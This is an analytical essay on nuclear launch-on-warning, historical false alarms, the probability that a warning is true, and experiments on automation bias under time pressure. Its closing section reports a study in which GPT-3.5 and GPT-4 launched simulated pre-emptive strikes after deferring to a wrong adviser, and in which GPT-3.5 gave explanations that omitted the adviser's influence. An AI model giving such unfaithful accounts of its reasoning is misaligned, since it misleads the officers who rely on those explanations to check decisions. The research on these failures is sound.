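In recent years, the United States has had about 400 missiles in silos with one warhead each, and about eight submarines at sea, each with 20 missiles carrying roughly four warheads apiece. If the president waited instead of launching on warning, the country might lose all 400 warheads in the silos, but the submarines would still have about 640. Some of the missiles launched on warning might also hit silos that Russia had already emptied.

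The president still faces three pressures to decide within minutes. The 400 missiles are useful only if they launch before the incoming warheads land, and planners have assigned targets to them. The president also hears about the choice in a one-minute briefing from the STRATCOM commander, and may have to overrule the commander's recommendation in order to wait. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the early days and later rejected them.

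The president may also fear that nobody will be left to give the order. In the same ChinaTalk discussion, Chris McGuire says the United States has planned extensively for an attack on its leaders. But a president would have to trust plans that had never been tested in a real attack.

Most of the pressure to decide quickly comes from policy. Governments write the war plans, decide what a leader's briefing contains and choose whether to keep missiles in silos. Proposals to end launch on warning are attempts to change those choices.

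The case for waiting depends much more on submarines staying hidden, and the two ChinaTalk speakers disagree about whether they will. McGuire is "profoundly worried" and thinks the United States can't count on hiding such large vessels over the next five to ten years, because AI will be able to pick out much fainter signals. Vaddi doesn't think the oceans are close to becoming transparent, but says even a 10% increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

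How worried a government should be about such a change depends on how many submarines it keeps at sea. The table assumes that the enemy has the same chance of finding and sinking each submarine and the losses are independent.

| Chance of losing each submarine | Chance of losing all, with one at sea | Chance of losing all, with eight at sea | Average warheads left from the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
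| 10% | 10% | almost none | 576 of 640 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.4% | 320 |
| 90% | 90% | 43% | 64 |

A president with eight submarines at sea could ride out an attack even if the enemy could sink half of them, while a country with only one at sea would be taking a serious risk even with a 10% chance of losing it. This comparison assumes that each submarine's survival is independent of the others', which may be too generous to the larger fleet, since a breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at once. A president also wouldn't know the true odds, and might launch on warning out of an exaggerated fear that the submarines were no longer safe.

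### How technology changes posture

This dependence on hidden submarines points to the best objection to the policy view, which is that governments choose their posture in response to technology. Launch on warning is itself an example, because no government could plan for it until it had sensors that could detect an incoming attack and missiles it could launch within minutes.

An enemy's technology can matter as much as a country's own. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), a Washington research institute, reported that China and Russia were increasingly concerned about an American first strike with non-nuclear weapons. They worried that they could not deter one, partly because a threat to respond with nuclear weapons might not be believed. A government that fears such a strike may adopt launch on warning. That is still a policy choice, but the government would have had less reason to consider it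 if its weapons had remained safe.

South Asian Voices accepts Talmadge's argument that politics and strategy are the main causes of escalation, and applies it to Kargil and Balakot. But it adds that India and Pakistan are closer together, less equal in power and more often in conflict than the Cold War superpowers were. A new weapon on one side, even if it is only a small improvement, could therefore make the other fear a first strike more than a similar weapon would have in the Cold War.

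Policy can also limit the effect of a new technology. In the same collection as Talmadge's study, Jacquelyn Schneider argued that dependence on a vulnerable, centralised information network gives both sides a reason to strike first. According to Grauer, Schneider expected crises to be more stable if both sides used more dispersed networks that could withstand an attack. Two governments with equally advanced computers could therefore have different amounts of time to decide, depending on how they connected those computers.

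But competition makes some of these choices difficult. Vaddi says the United States wants other countries to have secure retaliatory forces, because that makes nuclear war less likely. If a nuclear war began, however, the United States would want to find and destroy those forces, so it is unlikely to give up better ways of detecting submarines. Other governments have to plan for that.

### Where the three views part

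The three views of automation differ mainly on three questions of fact.

| Question | Automation shortens the time | Automation can give more time | Policy and posture set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can leaders trust a warning within minutes? | Often not, because software reports ambiguous signs before anyone can explain them | Yes, if software combines good data and people can check the result | They may not need to, if their weapons can survive |
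| Do people stay cautious when hurried? | Often not, because they accept the machine's conclusion | They can, if the machine leaves them time to use their own judgement | Mostly, because they know what nuclear war would cost |
| What do actual crises show? | Faster detection speeds up each side's reactions | Better information can expose a false fear | Leaders hold back even after serious provocation |

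The policy view depends least on how good the first warning is, because a president with a survivable force can wait for better evidence. It depends much more on how people decide when hurried, because a president with a survivable force may still not use the time it gives. If hurried people tend to choose the first option they hear, some presidents will launch on warning when they could have waited.

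On the third question, the same crisis can support all three views. Restraint may show that leaders are cautious, that they had good information, or that they were lucky. Telling these apart requires knowing what the leaders believed at the time, how long they had to decide, and what their warning systems showed.

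## Whether automation can make warnings reliable enough to trust in minutes

Declassified documents, memoirs and later investigations show how American, Soviet and Russian officers handled four false alarms between 1979 and 1995.

| Alarm | What the computers reported | How long it lasted | What exposed the error | Furthest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 1979 | An all-out attack, including over 200 submarine missiles | Under 6 minutes, by the official account | Satellites and radars had detected nothing | Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off |
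| United States, June 1980 | Two submarine missiles, then changing numbers | Minutes | Sensors had detected nothing, and screens in different places disagreed | Bomber crews started their engines, and the flying command post of American forces in the Pacific took off |
| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Five land-based missiles | Probably under 10 minutes | Satellite pictures showed no launch, and five missiles were too few | The alarm reached the General Staff |
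| Russia, January 1995 | One submarine missile | About 10 minutes | Satellites saw no launches from American missile fields, and the rocket flew away from Russia | Possibly a call to President Yeltsin |

### The American alarms

In *NORAD False Alarm*, William Odom (1979), a White House military aide, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter of the November alarm. Brown wrote that officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw within 60 seconds that the attack on their screens didn't match the data directly from the sensors. Senior officers then held a conference call and ruled the attack false. The next step would have been a call that included the president, but nobody thought it necessary.

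Brown had reason to reassure Carter, and the National Security Archive gives a more worrying account. It reports that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. If that is right, NORAD, which was responsible for judging the warning, still believed it after other officers had good reason not to.

The false alarm occurred while staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls newspaper reports that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

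The alarm of 3 June 1980 was easier to recognize as false. According to the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles at 2:26 a.m. and more 18 seconds later. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any missiles. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed a different attack. The numbers of missiles displayed followed no pattern that a real attack would produce.

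Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some zeros into twos, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. The alarm recurred on 6 June, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault.

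The most famous story about these alarms may describe the June one. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The June alarm did come in the middle of the night, and a fault that inserted twos could have produced the figure 2,200.

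### The alarms in Moscow

The Soviet warning satellites had been in service for only nine months when they produced the false alarm of 26 September 1983. They viewed the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space, with less interference from sunlit clouds. That night, as Forden explains, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the reflection from high clouds. The computer reported one launch and then several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack".

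The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But nobody could see a launch in the satellite pictures, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. Ryabikhin, quoted earlier, writes that the system's designers took such pictures away from the operators, so either they did this later or they never fully made the change. Petrov also thought that an attack out of the blue was unlikely, that the United States would not begin a war with five missiles, and that the new system was unreliable. Ground radar, which Physics Today describes as the more reliable source, could not have confirmed an attack until minutes later.

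Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks popular accounts exaggerate the danger when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The computer had apparently already sent the alarm up to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly. If the General Staff had believed this one, it and the political leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which readies the system to carry a launch order but fires nothing. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Forden is less confident, and thinks the Soviet Union might have launched if the glare had looked like hundreds of missiles. Podvig's case is more detailed, but it relies on memoirs and interviews because almost no Soviet documents are available.

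In 1995 Russian radar detected a real rocket, a Black Brant XII that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) shows that its upper stages and nose cone separated at heights and speeds much like those of a Trident, an American submarine missile. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded Russian radar before a main attack.

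Russian satellites could show that the American missile fields were quiet, but they did not cover the oceans from which other Tridents might be launched. That may be why Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes. An attack would have taken about as long, since a Trident fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected it.

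Norway had sent notice of the launch in advance, but the radar operators probably never received it. The day after the launch, Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Podvig doubts this, because no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed it and there is some evidence that Yeltsin saw the briefcase demonstrated that same day.

### The probability that an alarm is true

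These alarms accounted for few of the warning system's conference calls. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 calls about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or roughly one every four days, in addition to 3,703 routine calls. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists five alarms in that period that reached senior officers, none of them caused by an attack.

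The probability that an alarm is true depends on the chance of an attack before the alarm (p), the chance that the system detects a real attack (d) and the chance that it raises a false alarm when there is none (f):

**probability that the alarm is true = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)**

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm on a day without an attack, and a leader puts the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 10,000. Over a million such days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Of its roughly 1,099 alarms, 99 would be real, or 9%.

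| Chance of attack before the alarm | Alarm is true, with 0.1% false alarms | Alarm is true, with 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

If a leader comes to believe an attack is ten times more likely, their confidence in an alarm rises almost as much as if false alarms had become ten times rarer. A crisis can raise the leader's estimate that much in an afternoon, and the new estimate may be wrong. If the true chance of attack is still 1 in 10,000 but the leader believes it is 1 in 100, they will be 91% sure of an alarm that has only a 9% chance of being true.

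On the earlier figures for launch on warning, firing made sense if the probability of a real attack was above 87.5%, or above about 99% if the leader could still wait for a check. A calm leader would be far below both thresholds, even with the better system. A frightened leader would pass the 87.5% threshold with the ordinary system and reach 99% with the better system. A more reliable system can therefore make a frightened leader more willing to launch without waiting for the check.

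The real American system did worse than this example. It produced five serious false alarms in 547 days, a rate of about 0.9% a day. At that rate, the calm leader would have put the chance that an alarm was real at about 1%, and the frightened leader at 52%.

Engineers can also reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but the system then misses more attacks. If cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% lowered detection from 99% to 90%, the calm leader could still give an alarm a 47% chance of being real. Armed forces might reject this change because the system would miss one real attack in ten.

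### A second sensor

Suppose a satellite raises an alarm, and the calm leader now puts the chance of an attack at 9%. A radar that also detects 99% of attacks then reports one too. How much the radar report should raise the leader's estimate depends on whether the same thing could cause a false alarm in both systems.

| Chance that the radar repeats the satellite's false alarm | Probability of attack after both report it |
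|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% (same cause) | 9% |

In November 1979 the screens in several command posts agreed, but this didn't confirm the warning because they all showed the output of NORAD's computers. The satellites and the newer coastal radars also sent their data straight to each command post, which exposed the error. All the other sensors reported only through NORAD, so the command posts would have had no separate data to contradict an error in handling those reports. Soviet engineers had a similar problem with sunlight. Forden and colleagues explain that the engineers added satellites that viewed the United States from another angle, because glare was unlikely to cause errors in both kinds at once.

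A second sensor is often most useful when it detects nothing. If the radar detects nothing and its errors are independent, the calm leader's estimate falls from 9% to about 0.1%, and the frightened leader's from 91% to about 9%. Forden and colleagues consider this kind of reassurance the most important thing the American satellites had done by 2000.

A sensor's silence is evidence against an attack only if the sensor could have detected one by then. Officers sometimes applied this rule in their heads. After a radar reported missiles in June 1978, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start, because this radar was one of the last in the warning sequence. The conference call still took seven minutes to find the computer error. Software could apply the rule at once, but a leader who wants data from a radar that can't yet detect the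 missiles would still have to wait.

### RYAN and the attempt to forecast an attack

The Soviet Union also tried to use a computer to estimate the chance of an attack before any sensor detected one. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said that from 1981 the agency's "main objective" was not to miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting programme was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad looked for signs such as lights burning late in government buildings and drives to collect blood. In Moscow, a computer model compared Soviet and American power using about 40,000 weighted factors, with American power fixed at 100. Analysts thought the Soviet Union was safe from a surprise attack at a score of 60, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

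The model used US strength to infer US intentions. Nobody could test that inference, because the attack it was meant to predict never came. The search for signs was weak for a different reason: if the list is long enough, at least one sign will nearly always appear. If officers watch for 50 signs and each independently has a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary week, they have a 92% chance of seeing at least one that week.

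According to the National Security Archive, senior Soviet officials feared to varying degrees in autumn 1983 that the West would strike under cover of a NATO exercise. A 1990 report by a presidential advisory board, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". How much RYAN contributed to the fear is unclear. The documents in Jones's *The 1983 War Scare* (2013) suggest a mixture of bluster and real worry.

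Petrov's alarm came during this period. By the arithmetic above, a leader who believed, because of RYAN, that the chance of attack was 1 in 100 would have had to take a warning of five missiles very seriously. Petrov kept to a much lower estimate. A government that used AI both to forecast attacks and to judge sensor warnings would face the same danger, because a mistaken forecast of attack would make every false alarm look more convincing. If both programs used the same intelligence, they might also make the same mistake, so their agreement would be little evidence that either was right.

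### What machine learning can add

Ordinary engineering was enough to fix the faults behind the American alarms. After June 1980, NORAD added codes that detect altered messages, changed the format of its test messages, installed a display of what it was sending out and built a separate centre for testing software. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack, but now usually had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' first. According to the White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the command centres would also keep a secure phone link open until a review of the whole system was finished, so that a person could overrule a false computer display.

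Machine learning is better suited to noisy sensor data. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom later told Brzezinski the call had been "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". NORAD was already tracking objects in orbit and predicting when they would fall, so software that matched radar tracks against those predictions might have identified the debris in seconds.

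The filters and sensor checks that Agahi describes would do this kind of work. With enough years of satellite data, software could also learn what sunlit cloud looks like at each hour and season. But that data didn't exist in September 1983. Forden thinks this may have been the first time the rare alignment occurred since the satellites entered service, so a learning system would have had no example of it.

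In 1995, Russian computers raised the alarm over a Norwegian research rocket because it resembled a Trident missile. Software that compared the rocket more closely with known missiles might have made things worse by reporting the match with more confidence. To identify the rocket correctly, it would have needed an example of a large research rocket from that site, and Norway had never launched one so big.

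No one can measure how well warning software would perform in a nuclear missile attack, because none has ever happened. American satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, but a nuclear attacker might fire hundreds of missiles at once while jamming radars and destroying satellites, which Iraq did not do.

Even the false-alarm rate takes a long time to establish. To be 95% sure that a system raises a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 1,000, its owner needs about 3,000 consecutive days without one, or eight years. For 1 day in 10,000, it takes 82 years. Simulations can shorten the test, but they include only the problems that somebody thought of. GAO warned in 1981 that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Forden points out that the faulty chip raised its alarm only seven months after the simulated attack reached the live display.

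An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that false data can make a neural network misidentify an object with high confidence, and that an enemy who tampers with the training data can make the network learn the wrong things. They knew of no complete remedy. A false-alarm rate measured in peacetime therefore doesn't predict how often the system will fail against an enemy who looks for the rare inputs that fool it. Hart and Goldwater worried about a subtler trick, and asked whether the officers who dealt so well with bad data in June 1980 could have coped with a real attack that began with bad data.

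Combining all the data into a single assessment could also remove useful clues. In June 1980, officers grew suspicious partly because the command posts were seeing different attacks. Software of the kind described in the Pentagon's 2026 request, which would merge those reports into one picture with one confidence score, might have hidden the disagreement unless its designers took care to show it. Officers who trusted the software might not look for the disagreement. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) also points out that people normally can't see how an AI system reaches its conclusions.

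### Context and calls to the other side

Software can speed up the parts of verification that involve comparing data. Within seconds, it can check whether a message changed in transit, whether other sensors have detected the same object or should have by now, and whether the object is known debris. It can also calculate where a missile will land. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands, and the possible landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the conference call about the launch ended after five minutes, once NORAD knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Faster tracking might have ended the call sooner.

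Those missiles were real, and only their destination was in doubt. Even when a missile is heading for a country's territory, sensors cannot show whether the launch was deliberate, as Pakistan found when India accidentally fired one into its territory in 2022. Officers have to consider the political situation, the size of the attack and whether it makes military sense. Petrov's remark that nobody starts a war with five missiles was a judgement of this kind. A programmer could turn it into a rule, but an enemy who learned of the rule could begin with five missiles aimed at the command system.

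Sometimes the quickest way to find out whether a warning is real is to ask the other government. Norway's notice would probably have prevented the 1995 alarm if it had reached the radar crews, and a computer could easily pass on such notices. A message can also explain what the other side is seeing. When American bombers started their engines because of a false alarm in June 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react. A Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", but he wrote five days after the alarm, having read about it in the press.

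A denial is weak evidence during a suspected all-out attack, because an attacker would issue one too. Forden makes a similar argument about plans for Russia and the United States to share warning data, which is that Russia would never believe the United States would report its own attack. Calling the other government is more useful when only one or a few missiles are in the air, because a government that had launched by mistake would have every reason to admit it at once. The threatened country could then check the explanation by waiting to see whether more missiles followed.

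In June 1980, Odom concluded that the country can wait to respond to a warning only if its forces and leaders could survive the attack if it proved real. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom recommended an outside investigation of NORAD's computers and a command system that could survive a very large attack, so that the president could respond later and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

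## Whether people and AI advisers stay cautious when time is short

Stanislav Petrov distrusted his warning system partly because it was new. An officer who had worked for years with a system that never failed might have believed the same alarm. Psychologists call undue trust in a machine automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice, is called algorithm aversion.

Three extra minutes gained from faster software help a leader only if someone uses them to question a wrong warning, or believes the software when it correctly reports that an alarm is false. Researchers have measured both failures in experiments, but most participants were students or members of the public, and few experiments varied how much time people had.

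### A test modelled on Petrov's alarm

For the undergraduate thesis *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 1 minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and decide whether to strike first. The first four were practice, and after each one participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

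One group had no adviser. The other two groups also saw a risk assessment. They believed it came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao controlled its contents. One of these groups saw sensible assessments in all four practice crises. The other saw the adviser fail once, when it reported a very high risk in a quiet situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators gave little cause for alarm, but the adviser put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

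| Adviser | Share who launched a pre-emptive strike |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in practice | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once in practice | 9.1% |

These percentages are consistent with 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44. With groups that small, the reliable adviser's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that a trusted adviser can sway people towards a launch, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

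The adviser used the same 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves, so its warning gave them no new evidence. A real system might combine thousands of signals that its users never see, which would make trusting it more reasonable but its mistakes harder to catch. In the earlier model of a first strike, the threshold was 70%, so even someone who fully believed the 67% figure had a reason to wait. But Tao's participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%.

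All participants had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show that haste caused the mistaken launches. People given ten minutes might have deferred to the adviser just as often. Tao also had no group with a human adviser, and participants might have trusted an experienced officer just as much after four good assessments. About two-thirds of participants reported no relevant expertise.

If officers behaved like these participants, human approval would be a weaker safeguard than it looks. The earlier example of an automatic launch system assumed that an officer would catch nine false reports in ten, which left about a 0.3% chance of a mistaken launch in a 30-day crisis. In the fifth crisis, participants with no adviser resisted the false warning about that often, but those with the reliable adviser resisted it only about seven times in ten. That lower rate would raise the chance of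 a mistaken launch to about 0.9%.

### Officers in training and the general public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared AI advice with human advice. They showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. An adviser, described as either an algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs.

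People changed their answers more often for a human adviser than for an algorithm when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing. Tao's result may therefore come partly from people's ordinary tendency to defer to any adviser with a good record.

How often people changed their answers after seeing the algorithm's advice also varied with their experience of AI. People with the least background in AI changed about 20% of their answers, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about a technology are the most likely to overrate it. But the measure counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it doesn't show which group was most likely to defer to AI wrongly.

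In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, and they distinguished good advice from bad.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all trials analysed) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice (share of all trials analysed) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
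| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the algorithm. They were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, little better than guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for skill at the task. It could still reflect when each group was surveyed, because the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot and seen it make things up.

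The reported rejection rates may be too high. Kahn and colleagues describe the trials as easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they count 1,592 trials for the public, which is close to the roughly 1,560 easier rounds in which those 702 people would have received any AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them. If the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer, many of the trials counted as rejections were ones in which the participant had no reason to change the answer.

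Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often (8.5% of the time against 4.6%) when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. In the experiment, this supposed testing had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' trust as well placed, which it would be in ordinary military work. But officers using a nuclear warning system could face the same problem as the cadets, because a good peacetime record may be no guide to how the system performs in a real attack.

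### Mistakes in combat

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. It is unclear from their short account whether the crew distrusted the system or misread its display. If they misread it, better software would have helped only if it displayed the information more clearly.

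The opposite happened in 2003, when Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. An operator can follow such a practice without any personal bias towards machines, so choosing more sceptical operators would not be enough to prevent this kind of error.

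AI's contribution to mistakes in more recent wars is harder to determine. American commanders used the Maven targeting system heavily in Iran, but that does not show what part AI played in any one strike, including the one that hit a school in Minab in February 2026. To treat Minab as a case of automation bias, an investigator would need to know whether software proposed the target, how it classified the building, and what the people who approved the strike did to check the target.

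### What a shorter time limit does

*Shooting From the Hip* (Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, 2025) tested the effect of haste on people's decisions, without any AI. The researchers asked American adults how to respond to an international challenge, making some answer quickly and others think carefully first. The hurried participants chose more forceful and aggressive responses, while those who had to deliberate became more cooperative and diplomatic.

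Rathbun and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation. People who retaliate without weighing the consequences are more frightening to attack, so the habit may have protected them. The researchers also analysed American foreign policy documents from the Cold War and found that the language of deterrence was more closely associated with words for intuition than with words for deliberation. The documents can't show how quickly anyone decided, so the experiment is better evidence about decision time.

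Leaders may well know how destructive nuclear war would be, but this evidence suggests they are less likely to act on that knowledge when they have to answer at once. This weakens the view that the knowledge holds them back. However, giving a forceful answer in a survey is very different from launching a nuclear weapon, and most leaders have had more practice with crises than most survey participants.

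The best evidence on people using AI advisers under time pressure comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, repeated the task while able to see an AI system's estimates. In each session, they had a time limit for half of the images.

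In about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct estimate of their own after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The time limit did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. When hurried, the experts relied more on the AI and gave its estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. More experienced experts relied on it less.

The AI also made the experts more accurate overall and offset some of the harm from the time limit. A hospital might accept a few larger errors in exchange for better average results, but in a nuclear warning system a single large error could start a war, so better average accuracy would be much less reassuring.

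Other studies disagree about whether hurried people rely more on machines. Rosbach and colleagues cite one that found more reliance under time pressure and another that found less. A study of emergency medicine, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), cites an experiment in which people who had more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation.

Some of the disagreement may depend on whether people decide before or after they hear the advice. People who have already decided need time to take in new advice and change their minds, so haste makes them more likely to keep their first decision. People who hear the advice first may simply adopt it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes another experiment in which hurried people answered faster, and about as accurately, when the AI gave its recommendation before they had made a decision. Tao's participants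 also saw the adviser's assessment before they decided. A president would likewise hear the STRATCOM commander's recommendation before choosing. If that recommendation came from software, haste would probably make the president more likely to follow it.

Tao thinks people might take more care when millions of lives depend on the answer, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became warier of algorithms as the stakes rose. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to lose tended to defer more often to an AI that was wrong. Participants who took longer were better at keeping their own correct answers, but were also more likely to reject good advice. They chose their own pace, so greater confidence in their own judgement, rather than the extra time, may explain both results.

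The next table shows what the experiments with time limits can and can't separate.

| Decision | AI advice | Did the time limit vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive nuclear strike | Some participants had it | No |
| Identifying aircraft | From an algorithm or a human analyst | Yes, but the pictures also became harder |
| Responding to an international challenge | None | Yes |
| Estimating tumour cells | Each expert worked with and without it | Yes |

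None of these experiments varied both the time limit and the AI advice for a nuclear decision. The aircraft test comes closest to a military setting. Participants changed their answers more often in its harder rounds than in its easier ones, by about 3.5 percentage points after advice from an algorithm and about 4 points after advice from a human. But the harder rounds gave them less time and also a poorer view of the aircraft, which is itself a good reason to listen to someone else.

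### Playing the president

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation of the few minutes in which a president would have to respond to an attack. A participant wearing a headset plays the president, learns that missiles are on their way and must choose a response before the incoming missiles destroy the American missiles in silos. Princeton's programme on science and global security (SGS) reports that the sessions took place between September and December 2021. The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington.

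Most participants launched, but accounts of how many differ. In December 2021, Kütt said that most people had picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond", according to *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a Guardian article reposted by the research society ISPR. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, puts the share who launched at two-thirds, which would leave more than "very few" who did not. Kütt's description came while the sessions were still recent and may have covered fewer people.

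According to Riles, participants launched even after warnings that the information was uncertain or that the alarm might be false. Weiner thinks people in this position fall back on familiar language and habits, and try to protect military assets before human lives. The project consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations. In a Princeton SGS seminar abstract, Weiner and Kütt concluded that a president might not decide rationally under such an attack. The launch rates alone don't show how much of the problem was due to haste, because there is no comparable figure for people who had an hour to think.

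Part of the problem may have been that the simulated president received only three response options, and a hurried person may forget that doing nothing is a fourth. Weiner later tested this in a survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people held back when the list included an explicit option not to launch. Many of them would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths, which suggests that they wanted to avoid launching but would not have thought to refuse.

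In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente report the same pattern and conclude that people form their preferences about nuclear use at the moment of decision, partly from the options in front of them. Adding options can also make a strike more likely. Scientific American describes surveys in which Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and others asked Americans about a nuclear attack on Iran that would save American troops. When participants could choose between no strike, a bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill two million, more of them chose the smaller bomb than when it was the only bomb offered. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the article from this research, describes how one option can make people see another as acceptable when they would otherwise reject it.

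A president with a one-minute briefing would depend heavily on such a list. Vaddi's suggestion that AI could help with a president's options assumes that the list is sound. If software drafts three good strike options and leaves out waiting, it may push a president towards a launch without making a factual error.

### Language models in simulated crises

An AI adviser's judgement may also change with the situation. Tao gave the five North Korean crises to two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and ran each model ten times with each kind of adviser. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched when it had no adviser. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of its ten runs and GPT-4 in four. If a military used one AI system to check another, the second could therefore repeat the first one's mistake.

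The models' explanations were often misleading. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, the explanation cited the warning indicators and did not mention the adviser, although the model had never launched on the same indicators without the adviser. An officer who used such an explanation to check the decision would have wasted time.

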